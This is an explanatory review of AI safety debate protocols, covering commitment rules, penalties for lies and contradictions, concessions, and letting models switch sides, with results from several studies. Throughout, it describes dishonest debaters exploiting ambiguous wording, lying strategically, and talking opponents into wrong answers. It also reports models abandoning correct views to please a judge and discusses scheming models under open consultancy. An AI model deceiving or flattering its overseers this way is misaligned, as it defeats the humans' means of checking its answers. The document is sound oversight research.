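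In the iceberg debate, for example, numbering the claim that the iceberg's displacement increases would preserve its exact wording but would not settle whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the honest debater quotes the claim back, the dishonest one can admit writing it and say that its current reading is what it meant all along.

Barnes and colleagues found that explaining the switch to the judge might sometimes work, but not reliably. They expected the problem to get worse with less familiar concepts, since displacement is fairly easy to understand.

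Banning any change in a term's meaning would cause problems for honest debaters. A commenter on the writeup pointed out that a debater making a correct argument might use x to mean 2 in one place and 4 in another, having squared the number in between. Readers can usually see this from the context, but a judge who enforced one meaning per term could rule against a sound argument.

Besides using cross-examination, Barnes and Christiano tried to reduce the ambiguity that debaters had to resolve. It can be unclear whether a statement is true, as with "The King of France is bald" when France has no king, so they had debaters argue about which of two answers to a question was better.

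They used a person called a question-definer to settle what the original question meant. Debaters could ask this person about its wording, and the answers were final. The question-definer knew about as much physics as the judge and saw neither the debate nor the correct answer, so could not favour the side that needed a particular reading. This prevented arguments over the meaning of the question, but not over phrases that the debaters introduced themselves.

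### Recent studies with fixed positions

Recent experiments often set in advance what debaters must defend, but usually in every condition, so their results do not show what effect the commitment has.

Carro and colleagues came closest to testing a commitment rule in their 2026 study, when they required each debater to keep to one general position throughout. For instance, a debater defending a false claim about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had to argue consistently with the false position that such aircraft had never existed. The rule was meant to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording, because the researchers worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same position and word it differently.

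Human judges became more accurate after these debates, but every debate in the study required debaters to commit to claims in advance, so the results do not isolate the effect of that requirement. Advisers in consultancy also had to commit, and their judges did not become more accurate, so holding a single adviser to one position was not enough to help.

Elasky and colleagues instead required the critic to record whether it agreed with the proposer's solution before either side made a speech, and neither could switch afterwards. For the three pairs of models where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often in debate than in consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often. The adviser in consultancy also had to stand by its solution, so the improvement more likely came from having a critic than from the commitment.

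For those same pairs, the judge reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether or not it saw the rebuttals, so a rule holding debaters to their opening claims could have changed few verdicts. Such a rule might matter more in longer debates, or with debaters that have learned to use their later turns well.

Committing to a position also does not ensure that the debater chose it honestly. Carro and colleagues (2025) let models pick a side after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them. The models often abandoned the view they had expressed earlier for the side the judge would prefer, but rarely did so without the description. A commitment made at that point would hold them to a position they had picked to please the judge.

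## Penalties for contradictions and caught lies

Commitments restrain a debater only if breaking them carries a penalty. Under the strictest rule, a debater caught in one lie loses the debate. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a version of this, telling judges to punish misleading behaviour that the opponent exposes, even if the original question then goes unanswered. Barnes and colleagues paired the rule with the instruction to assume that at least one debater is completely honest.

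### Why the best debaters would never lie

If we assume that one debater never misleads anyone, proof that Alice has told a single lie means that Bob is the honest one, and the judge can rule for him without weighing the rest of their arguments. The judge can also accept any claim that both debaters agree on, because the honest one would have objected if it were false.

Both debaters might lie during training, but honesty is still the best strategy if it wins more than half of its debates against any dishonest strategy. A debater who sometimes lies then wins less than half the time against an honest opponent, and would do better by becoming honest, because an honest debater wins at least half the time against anyone. When both debaters play as well as possible, neither lies, so how the judge would treat two liars doesn't affect the outcome.

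This argument assumes that an honest debater can expose lies and that the judge will act on them. Irving and colleagues thought judges might find the rule unnatural, so they expected explicit instructions to be important. For example, if Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still be tempted to believe the powerful one.

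Replying to abramdemski's *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Christiano said that if there is time left for a challenge and nobody makes one, the judge should assume each debater could have defended everything they said. Under this rule, the judge accepts a lie as true if the opponent fails to notice it.

The rule can also require a verdict against the correct answer. If Alice has the right answer but invents a fact to support it, and Bob exposes the invention, Alice loses. That may be acceptable in training, where the aim is to teach a model not to invent facts and the model later answers questions without a debate. But someone who used the debate itself to settle a question would get the wrong answer.

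### Mistaken accusations

Judges cannot always tell whether a debater has lied. Elasky and colleagues point out that in debates about code, a wrong step-by-step account of what a program does, or a bad counterexample, can look persuasive to a judge that does not run the program. If one lie loses the debate, a dishonest debater has a strong reason to use false evidence of this kind to accuse an honest opponent of lying.

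Judges disagree about contradictions as well as lies, even though they can identify a contradiction by comparing two statements, without knowing which is true. *Privacy Washing* (2026) had three AI judges, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, decide whether pairs of statements from companies' privacy policies contradicted each other. On one collection of policies, the Google judge found a contradiction in 6.5% of pairs, the Anthropic judge in 13.0% and the OpenAI judge in 16.4%. On another collection, the figures were 11.6%, 19.6% and 20.5%. A majority of the judges confirmed 32 contradictions in the first collection, but all three agreed on only 12 of them.

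The choice of judge changed the number of contradictions found in the first collection by a factor of two and a half, even though the study used privacy policies rather than debates and nobody was trying to win. If each contradiction meant an automatic loss, the choice of judge would decide many debates.

### Lying less without winning more

Barnes and colleagues themselves raised a different problem, which is that training might never make an initially dishonest model honest. If the judge reliably prefers complete honesty to any dishonesty but does not reliably reward smaller improvements, a debater that cuts its lies from ten to five may still lose every debate. Training reinforces whatever earns more reward, so it might not reinforce that improvement.

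A commenter on their writeup replied that the rule would still reward improvement when both debaters are dishonest. The one that lies more blatantly will usually be the first to tell a lie that the opponent can expose. Suppose Alice tells such a lie in 20% of rounds and Bob in 10%, and the debate ends in the first round when only one of them does so. Alice will lose about 69% of the time, and can improve her chances by lying less.

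This reward shrinks when both debaters lie almost constantly. If in 99% of rounds Alice tells a lie that Bob can expose, and in 90% Bob tells one that Alice can expose, both have lied in 89% of rounds, and the judge has no simple way to choose between them. The commenter also noted that the reward depends on how judges treat lies about side issues, because a debater cornered on a point will start to argue that it is irrelevant.

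A debater who has already lied has no incentive to stop, since admitting the lie loses the debate. Irving and colleagues considered using a new pair of debaters for each turn, each rewarded only for its own statements, so that a later debater has no reason to defend an earlier one's lie. The judge would then have to score every turn separately. They compare this to Go, where an amateur can easily tell who won but not which moves were mistakes. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* favours scores that do not have to add up to zero, so that one dishonest answer need not give a debater a reason to keep lying, but acknowledges that it offers little argument for this choice.

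### Why Michael and colleagues dropped the rule

Michael and colleagues left the rule out of their debates about science-fiction stories, partly because even their skilled debaters could misread a story and say something false by accident. The judge, who had not read the story, could not always tell whether a debater had lied. The researchers also wanted to see which standards the judges would develop for themselves. They asked judges only for the probability that each answer was the one the question writer had marked as correct.

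The judges came to punish lies anyway, usually turning strongly against a debater caught in an obvious one. This sometimes led them to the wrong verdict. In some debates, the dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied. In another, the debater with the correct answer had misread part of the story. At least one debater with the correct answer lied, believing it would help.

The researchers classified the wrong verdicts and found that in 8% of them, about two debates out of 24, the debater with the correct answer had said something false and been exposed. Such errors do happen, but two cases are too few to tell much about how often. An automatic loss would have required the same wrong verdicts, and could have added more in debates where the judge overlooked a small mistake and chose correctly.

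A penalty for lying also works only if the debate lasts long enough for someone to expose the lie. In 25% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Michael and colleagues expect a norm against exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve, because good debaters will make fewer innocent mistakes. They did not run any debates under the strict rule, so their results cannot show whether dropping it raised or lowered the number of wrong verdicts.

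### How often repeated questions produce a contradiction

Cross-examination makes innocent mistakes more dangerous, because the questioner can put one question to many frozen copies and show the judge a single answer. The calculation here is an illustration and does not come from any of the studies. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each copy independently gives the first with probability p. The chance that n copies all give the first answer is pⁿ, and the chance that they all give the second is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the questioner gets both answers, and so has a contradiction to show, is therefore:

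P(contradiction) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table compares a dishonest debater whose copies choose between two meanings at random, one whose copies prefer the same meaning 90% of the time, and an honest debater who misspeaks 2% of the time.

| Copies questioned | Random choice (p = 0.5) | Usual preference (p = 0.9) | Honest, with slips (p = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 18% | 4% |
| 5 | 94% | 41% | 10% |
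| 10 | 99.8% | 65% | 18% |
| 20 | More than 99.9% | 88% | 33% |

Asking more questions catches more dishonest debaters, but also more honest ones. A dishonest questioner can increase the honest debater's risk further by asking about several statements. With ten questions on each of five statements, the chance that the honest debater contradicts themselves at least once rises to 64%.

Suppose both debaters answer ten questions about one statement, and each answer has a 2% chance of being inconsistent if the debater is honest and a 10% chance if it is dishonest. In 53% of debates, only the dishonest debater contradicts itself, and in 6%, only the honest one does. In the remaining 40% or so, both do or neither does, and the judge must decide some other way. An automatic loss for self-contradiction would therefore produce the wrong verdict in about one of every nine debates it settled.

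A penalty for contradiction also misses any debater whose copies all give the same false answer (p = 1), whether sincerely or not.

Showing the judge all ten answers removes most of the danger to the honest debater, because the judge can then ignore a single stray answer and penalise only a larger split. The next table gives the chance of a penalty under three possible rules, again with ten copies.

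| Rule | Random choice (p = 0.5) | Usual preference (p = 0.9) | Honest, with slips (p = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any disagreement counts | 99.8% | 65% | 18% |
| At least two answers must differ from the rest | 98% | 26% | 1.6% |
| At least three answers must differ from the rest | 89% | 7% | 0.1% |

Requiring two dissenting answers cuts the honest debater's risk by more than 90% and still catches almost every debater who answers at random. It catches far fewer debaters who usually prefer one meaning, but the honest debater can often beat them without relying on a penalty by attacking that meaning. The sliding-window check on stated probabilities also tolerates occasional honest errors.

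Ten answers of up to 200 characters each could give the judge 2,000 characters to read, eight times the limit for an argument under Barnes and colleagues' rules. Reporting only how many copies gave each answer would be shorter, but someone would have to group answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently.

The calculation also assumes that copies make errors independently. A badly worded question that confuses an honest debater may confuse several copies in the same way, so a seven-to-three split could result from the wording rather than dishonesty.

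### Penalties that grow with the error

A graded penalty can reward a debater for being less misleading, which an automatic loss often doesn't do. One example is the logarithmic score that Barnes and Christiano propose for stated probabilities.

This score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that debaters get the highest average score by stating what they really believe. If the true probability is p and the debater says q, the average loss compared with stating p is:

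average loss = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The loss is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. In Barnes and Christiano's example of a claim with a 98% chance of being true, the average loss is about 0.086 for saying 99.99% and about 0.004 for saying 99%. A debater that overstates its confidence can therefore improve its score by moderating the claim, even if it still overstates slightly. The judge still has to find out whether the claim was true, so this kind of penalty only works for claims that a debate can narrow down to something checkable.

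Scores can also discourage risky lies. Irving and colleagues compare a losing debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which worsens the average result but gives some chance of winning. They suggest that the judge give one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the opponent the negative of that score.

Suppose Bob would score −0.2 for certain by arguing honestly. If he lies, there is a 40% chance that the lie works and he scores 0.3, and a 60% chance that Alice exposes it and he scores −0.9. If only winning or losing counts, Bob should lie, because honesty always loses and the lie wins 40% of the time. With graded scores, he should be honest, because the lie earns −0.42 on average.

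Michael and colleagues ranked human debaters on a leaderboard using a graded score, the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to the debater's answer. A probability of 50% scored −1, 10% about −3.3 and 1% about −6.6. This penalizes gambling heavily, since a lie with an even chance of leaving the judge's probability at 90% or at 1% would score about −3.4 on average, slightly worse than a guaranteed 10%.

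That score depends on what the judge believes, so it doesn't penalize a successful lie. It also heavily penalizes an honest debater when the judge is confidently wrong. In human debates, 12% of verdicts where the judge was at least 95% confident were wrong, and each would have given the debater with the correct answer a score of about −4.3 or lower.

Barnes and Christiano propose that debaters pay to choose the next part of the debate, as a small penalty for stalling. If only one debater is willing to pay, that debater chooses. If both are willing, one is picked at random to choose.

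The penalty has to be small, because honest debaters incur it too. If it were 5% of the value of winning, an honest debater who incurred it in every round of the twenty-round debate about prime numbers would lose everything gained by winning. At 0.5%, the honest debater would lose 10% of that value, but a dishonest debater could stall for ten times as many rounds for the same total penalty.

### Penalties that exist only in the instructions

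No published experiment appears to have compared verdicts with and without a penalty for contradictions. In several recent studies, language models are told that contradictions will count against them, but this warning may not change how a model argues or how a judge decides.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), Prasad and Nguyen's prompts warned debaters that "Internal contradictions severely damage your case" and that "Shifting or contradicting your own arguments damages credibility". Ten language models held 60 debates about policy proposals, each with three speeches a side. After every speech, the models privately estimated their chance of winning.

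The study was about overconfidence. The models' average stated chance of winning rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% at the end, although only one side of each debate could win. Every debate used the warning, so there was nothing to compare it with. The policy proposals also had no agreed right answer, so nobody could count wrong verdicts.

The AI judges were unreliable as well. Judges disagreed about who won, and the same judge could reach different verdicts on identical debates. The side opposing the proposal won about 70% of the time, although the researchers had tried to balance the topics. Even if the warning had made debaters more consistent, these verdicts could not have shown whether it helped judges find the truth.

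The results are more useful as a caution about stated probabilities. Some of the models debated identical copies of themselves after being told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, yet their average stated chance rose to 57.1%. Prasad and Nguyen had told the models to treat the numbers as bets of money, which suggests that describing a penalty may not be enough to get accurate probabilities. Training on a scoring rule might work better, but the study did not test it.

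*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) used another prompt of this kind for debates about errors in a model's response. The prompt listed a contradiction among the tests that could reverse the result, warned of penalties for repetition and unsupported claims, and asked each debater to name one way its own argument might fail. Because it combined so many requests, a better result could not be attributed to the warning about contradictions alone.

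Carro and colleagues required each model debater to keep to one position, reminded it that winning was the main objective, and forbade it to concede. Under those instructions, a debater that detects a contradiction in its own case has an incentive to hide it.

Other researchers have measured consistency as a mark of good debating. *R-Debater* (2025) reports that a system that retrieves past arguments from a database was more coherent from turn to turn than the systems it was compared with. But coherence doesn't show that an answer is correct, since a dishonest debater can also be coherent.

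*The Confident Liar* (2026) comes closest to imposing an automatic penalty. An AI evaluator gives each response one to three points each for following instructions, justification and evidence, so the total is normally between three and nine. The total becomes zero if the evaluator finds a major internal contradiction, invented evidence, a breach of the assigned role's rules or incoherent text. The score measures the quality of the reasoning, not whether the penalty improves a judge's verdicts.

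To test that, judges could announce in advance that they would penalise lies as heavily as possible, as Michael and colleagues suggested. Researchers could then compare the verdicts with those under more lenient standards. They would also need to count the honest debaters who lost because of a slip.

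## Letting debaters concede a point or change sides

If admitting a mistake loses the debate, a debater will keep defending its mistakes. Concession rules reduce the penalty for admitting them. Some let a debater accept one objection and continue with the rest of its case, while others let it switch to the opponent's answer.

### Conceding a single objection

In the 2019 rules from Barnes and colleagues, each debater must concede or challenge every objection to its own argument once both have written their objections. A conceded objection becomes part of the debater's argument. A challenged one can become the subject of the next round, so a debater who challenges an objection may risk losing the whole debate over it.

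The researchers let the dishonest debater pick the one challenged objection that goes forward. Suppose an honest debater faces three objections and would win the disputes over them 95%, 90% and 60% of the time. If it challenges all three, its opponent will pick the third, and its chance of winning the debate will be 60%. It may do better to concede the third objection, even though that objection is probably wrong.

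If the debaters concede every objection, the judge decides straight away. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that a full debate would more likely than not have shown each conceded objection to be valid, and that the debaters have missed no obvious objection that would have succeeded.

Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that a judge would be wrong to infer that a conceded objection is probably valid. A debater concedes or challenges an objection depending on which gives it the better chance of winning, whether or not the objection is valid. If the dishonest debater has only a 10% chance of winning, it gains by raising any objection with a better chance than that, such as one that would succeed 20% of the time. The honest debater would win that dispute 80% of the time, but if conceding leaves it with an 85% chance of winning the debate, it concedes. The judge then wrongly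 assumes the objection is probably valid.

A debater who is losing has the opposite incentive. If conceding would leave it with a 10% chance of winning, it should challenge any objection it has more than a 10% chance of defeating, including many that are valid. A judge who reads concessions as weakness and challenges as confidence could therefore favour the wrong side.

Changing the instruction to the judge would also change what the debaters do. If the judge gives conceded objections little weight, conceding barely hurts a debater's chances, and debaters will concede objections they could have defeated. If the judge gives them more weight, debaters will challenge more often, and the remaining concessions will be better evidence. But a minor objection can be valid and still have little effect on the verdict, so conceding it may do the debater little harm whatever the judge assumes. Barnes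 and colleagues did not settle on a better instruction.

A debater can also concede one step of an argument to attack another. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can concede that the remaining ice displaces more water than before, then object that this does not make the water spill. The concession fixes one meaning of "the iceberg" and moves the debate to the step that fails under that meaning.

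### Unanswered arguments

In American policy debate, judges normally treat a "dropped" argument, one the other team never answered, as conceded. Judges who follow the *General Debate Judge Guide* accept a dropped argument as valid even if they disagree with it, because pointing out errors is the opposing team's job.

Other competitive formats are less strict. According to Vancouver Debate's *Concede (or “Concession”)*, judges in Public Forum debate generally treat silence as agreement, but the team that benefits must still explain why the point matters. In World Schools and British Parliamentary debate, silence does not always count as agreement.

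Policy debaters also have a standard way to use concessions against an opponent. One team argues that a plan would wreck the economy and that economic collapse causes nuclear war. The other replies that the plan would save the economy and that economic collapse prevents nuclear war. Either reply would work alone, but together they imply that the plan causes nuclear war. The first team concedes both and wins the point. Conceding exposes the contradiction more clearly than disputing either reply would.

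Policy debate's rule on silence would be risky in AI debate. It gives debaters a reason to raise more arguments than the opponent can answer, and a false claim often takes fewer words to make than to correct. The 2019 rules avoid part of this problem by requiring debaters to mark each objection as conceded or challenged, so the judge doesn't have to guess what silence means. These marks don't count toward a debater's character limit.

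### Debaters who do not know they are losing

Debaters can concede sensibly only if they know how well they are doing. At the end of 61.7% of the policy debates that Prasad and Nguyen ran between language models, both sides put their own chance of winning above 75%. The two chances cannot add up to more than 100%, so at least one debater in each of these pairs was badly overconfident. The AI judges' verdicts were too unreliable to show which side was losing each debate.

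When models debated identical copies of themselves, their average stated chance of winning still rose from 64.1% to 75.2% over the debate, so unequal opponents do not explain the rise. Prasad and Nguyen compare their models with human college debaters, who in an earlier study put their chances at 65% on average before debating. The humans' estimates varied much more than the models', which suggests that the humans took more account of the particular debate.

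Overconfidence could lead a model to challenge too many objections, if it overestimates its chance of defeating them, or to concede them too readily, if it overestimates how well the rest of its case is going. The effect on resigning is clearer, because a debater who expects to win has no reason to resign. Irving and colleagues' original game ends when a debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, and an overconfident debater may never reach that point.

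Prasad and Nguyen somewhat limited the rise in models' confidence by prompting them to consider why their opponent might win as well as why they might win themselves. With this prompt, average confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1% during the debate.

### Adopting the opponent's answer

A debater with a fixed side may have to keep defending it after its case has failed. In one debate, two models argued over how to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and which intermediate result was needed. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, since (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6 and defended it for five rounds without giving a complete solution. By the fourth round, it was calling its opponent's solution valid but objecting to its use of fractions.

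*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when models are allowed to change sides. The researchers used expert-level multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, all released in 2024 or 2025, and kept 620 cases in which the two models in a pair disagreed and exactly one was right.

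Their procedure, which they call disagreement resolution, works as follows:

1. Each model reads the other's answer and reasoning.
2. It lists every point on which they conflict and says whose argument is stronger on each.
3. It keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. The models repeat this for up to five turns, stopping when they agree.
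5. A weaker model acts as judge and gives the verdict. It may reject an answer that both models support.

The two baselines were a five-round debate with fixed sides and a setup in which the two models advised the judge without seeing each other's arguments. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Without help, they answered an average of 19.6% of these questions correctly. The table shows how often the verdict was correct, averaged over the question sets and judges.

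| Models | Stronger model alone | Two separate advisers | Debate with fixed sides | Models may switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Both pairs | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Letting models switch sides beat fixed-side debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, questions and judge, and the gain was statistically significant in eight of those 10. But fixed-side debate was a weak baseline. Judges who read those debates were right slightly less often than the 50% they would have achieved by picking at random between the two disputed answers.

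Always trusting the stronger model would have given the correct answer 64.6% of the time, compared with 62.1% when the models could switch sides. But a supervisor can't count on knowing which model is stronger on the questions at hand. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on a reduced set of questions where each model was initially right about half the time, so that trusting either one would score about 50%. Switching still beat fixed-side debate in 11 of 12 combinations, and its verdicts were correct about 59% of the time on average, compared with 42% for fixed-side debate. The discussion therefore did more than lead both models to the answer of whichever one was usually right.

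GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking did better when they could switch sides than the stronger of them did alone. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, judges did better when the two models advised them separately. This gap was widest on Humanity's Last Exam, where 57–58% of verdicts were correct with separate advisers but only 38–39% when the models could switch. Claude had started with the right answer on 63.6% of those questions, so the discussion often led the pair to abandon it.

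### How often models gave up correct answers

Jiang and colleagues recorded what each model did on every turn while the two still disagreed. Their percentages imply the following rates of switching.

| Model | Gave up its answer when right | Gave up its answer when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

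GPT-4o conceded about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so its concessions gave almost no information about which answer was correct. Kimi K2 Thinking was much more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, which helps explain why its pair did better.

Confidence ratings did not make up for this. The models mostly reported high confidence in their final answer, whether or not it was correct. Jiang and colleagues converted the ratings to probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%, then measured the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). A perfect score is 0, and always reporting 50% gives 0.25. Each of the four models scored between 0.24 and 0.28 across all the decisions in their data, so the ratings were about as useful as a constant 50%.

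Jiang and colleagues prove that if the average squared error of both models is at most β when the discussion ends, they will agree on the right answer at least 1 − 8β of the time. This bound falls to zero at β = 0.125. The models in the experiment averaged twice that error, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the success they had.

GPT-4o switched readily in Jiang and colleagues' study, while Prasad and Nguyen found models to be overconfident. The studies used mostly different models and gave them different goals, which may explain the difference. Prasad and Nguyen's models were competing, whereas Jiang and colleagues told theirs to look for errors on both sides and adopt corrections. A comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes AI debaters as too eager to agree and poor at taking on a debater's incentives. How readily a model concedes may depend heavily on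 its instructions, which makes a concession harder to interpret.

### Judges who accept any agreement

In theory, the judge checks the answer that the models agree on. In practice, GPT-4o-mini accepted it in 605 of 607 cases, although its instructions allowed it to overrule them. The models were still in disagreement at the end in only 12 cases. Jiang and colleagues express the judge's accuracy approximately as:

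accuracy ≈ P(both models right) + q × P(models still disagree)

Here q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. Since the models agreed about 98% of the time, the verdict was nearly always the answer they agreed on, and q hardly mattered. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap". The only model that had the right answer has stopped defending it, so the judge doesn't hear the objection that fixed-side debate would always provide.

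Letting debaters switch sides helped only the weakest judges. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge alongside GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and ranked the three on each question set by how well they did without help. Compared with fixed-side debate, switching raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges but lowered it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the other two groups. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can learn from the conflict between debaters, which is lost when the debaters agree.

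Human judges might also learn more from a fixed-side debate than these small models did, as the results of Carro and colleagues suggest.

The two conditions also differed in ways other than the right to switch. Models in the debates argued to win, while models in the cooperative version, which could switch, were told to compare both cases fairly. The judge read the whole of each debate, but mainly the final answers and reasons from the cooperative version. To isolate the effect of switching, researchers would have to rerun the cooperative version with the same instructions and transcripts but forbid the models to change their answers.

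Finally, Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that debate and disagreement resolution are "similarly vulnerable" if a model is fundamentally dishonest, which seems too favourable to their method. In a fixed-side debate, a dishonest debater has to persuade the judge while an opponent keeps objecting. If debaters can switch sides, it can persuade the opponent instead, and the judge will probably accept the result.

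They did try one manipulation that resembles dishonesty. On GPQA, they told one model to flatter the other and maximise the chance that it would adopt the flatterer's position. Accuracy stayed at 67–68%. But the flattering model was not deliberately defending a wrong answer, so its flattery could help a correct answer as easily as a wrong one.

### A critic that may agree

In Elasky and colleagues' proposer-critic debates, the critic may accept the proposer's solution, but only before the speeches begin. Both debaters can win or both can lose, because the judge decides whether the solution is correct, not which debater argued better.

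Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they added competition-level mathematics. The comparison was open consultancy, which has no critic.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. A judge who accepts everything can score misleadingly well on ordinary accuracy. On the logic puzzles, accepting every solution from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would have given an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, where 1 is perfect. The table also includes versions without rebuttals, in which the judge saw only the solution and, in debate, the critic's first response.

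| Task | Debater / judge | Debate | Debate, no rebuttals | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
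| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight cases (both on logic, two on mathematics and one on code). Julian Michael, who worked on the earlier human debates, commented that macro-F1 might favour debate simply because it gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are more evenly split. The researchers then reported plain accuracy, which rose significantly in the same five cases, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points.

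Some of these gains arose because consultancy lowered the judge's score. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it read only the solution and 0.746 after a full debate, so the critic did not help. Its score fell to 0.682 in consultancy, where it heard the proposer defend the solution. The gains also depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. On code, a simpler prompt cut the gain for the stronger Qwen pair from 14.0 points to 7.3.

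For debate to help, the critic has to be better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. It is not enough that models check solutions better than they write them. That was true of every pair in the original study on logic and code, but debate did not help two of them. In the three pairs that improved, the judge's score after debate was within three points of the critic's own, which suggests that the judge mostly adopted the critic's opinion.

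A judge who relies on the critic this much is less accurate when the critic is wrong. For the three Qwen and gpt-oss pairs, Elasky and colleagues report recall, roughly the share of solutions that the judge labelled correctly, of 78–90% when the critic was right and 47–56% when it was wrong. Critics may also be wrong more often on questions that are hard anyway, so their errors may not explain the whole gap. Most of these errors were agreements with wrong solutions, which left the judge hearing two supporters of a wrong answer and no opponent, much as in an agreement trap.

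The rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so the improvement came from one independent check by a model that was free to approve the solution. On code, a second adviser did not help as much as this check. When two models solved each problem separately and defended their answers, the judge scored lower than it did with debate.

None of these experiments compares a critic that may agree with one that must object, so they do not show whether permission to agree reduces wrong verdicts. A critic that must object would give the judge a reason to doubt every solution, right or wrong. Which rule works better probably depends on how well the judge can dismiss bad objections.

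Michael's broader reservation was that, without opposed debaters, the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a model that grades answers with some extra help. He thought research on supervising AI should test the adversarial case. The researchers accepted that their debates were not adversarial and described how they might reward agreement in training. Under this scheme, one debater gains and the other loses when they disagree, but when they agree, neither gains and both lose if the answer is wrong.

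Suppose each gain or loss is one point, the judge is always right, and the critic thinks the solution has probability p of being correct. Agreeing earns p − 1 on average and disagreeing earns 1 − 2p, so the critic should agree only if p is above two-thirds. But if the judge accepts whatever the debaters agree on, agreeing loses no points. The critic should then agree whenever it thinks it is more likely to lose the argument than win it, even if it knows the solution is wrong.

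### Choosing a side at the start

A model can also choose its side before the debate begins and then keep to it. Like conceding, this lets the model avoid defending an answer it judges to be wrong.

Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) argues for letting a model choose which answer to defend, even when it may be scheming (pretending to cooperate while pursuing its own aims). The argument requires developers to train the model to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. If true answers are easier to argue for, such a model will choose them whatever its motives. The method fails wherever a false answer is more convincing.

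Akbir Khan, whose earlier paper compared debates with and without judges' questions, doubted that a judge hearing only one adviser could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Khan gave the example of whether the square root of 3 is rational. A capable adviser can argue plausibly for either answer, and a non-expert judge might accept whichever argument it sees. In a debate, the judge can compare both arguments.

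Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with what they call open debate, where one debater chooses its answer and an opponent must defend the other. They created both by relabelling existing transcripts. They asked the debater model which answer it would give on its own, then marked the debater assigned that answer as the one who chose. No model picked a side before arguing, and the open debates differed from ordinary ones only in their labels, so these debates cannot show whether choosing a side changes how a model argues.

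The relabelling does show what happens when the more capable model is wrong. In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to accept the adviser's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often, but also rejected correct ones slightly more often. Which method was more accurate overall depended on how often the model chose correctly. Open consultancy did better on questions about texts that the judge could not read, and the two were roughly equal on the other tasks.

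For training, Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that the judge notices when the stronger model is wrong, because a judge who believes everything also rewards every mistake. They also suggest a version in which both debaters choose their answers freely and may pick the same one. Elasky and colleagues' critic is similar, but it can only accept or reject the proposer's answer, not offer its own.

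### Leaving the debate undecided

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a research plan from Anthropic and New York University that lets a judge leave a debate undecided if neither debater presents a complete and convincing case. This rule is meant to limit the damage from obfuscated arguments, since the judge does not have to accept a long argument that nobody can refute.

The experiments in that update did not test letting the judge leave a debate undecided, because the judge had to choose one of two answers every time. Allowing undecided debates would make results harder to compare, since a judge who leaves every difficult debate undecided will give few wrong verdicts. Researchers would have to report how many debates went undecided and how many of those the judge would otherwise have got right.

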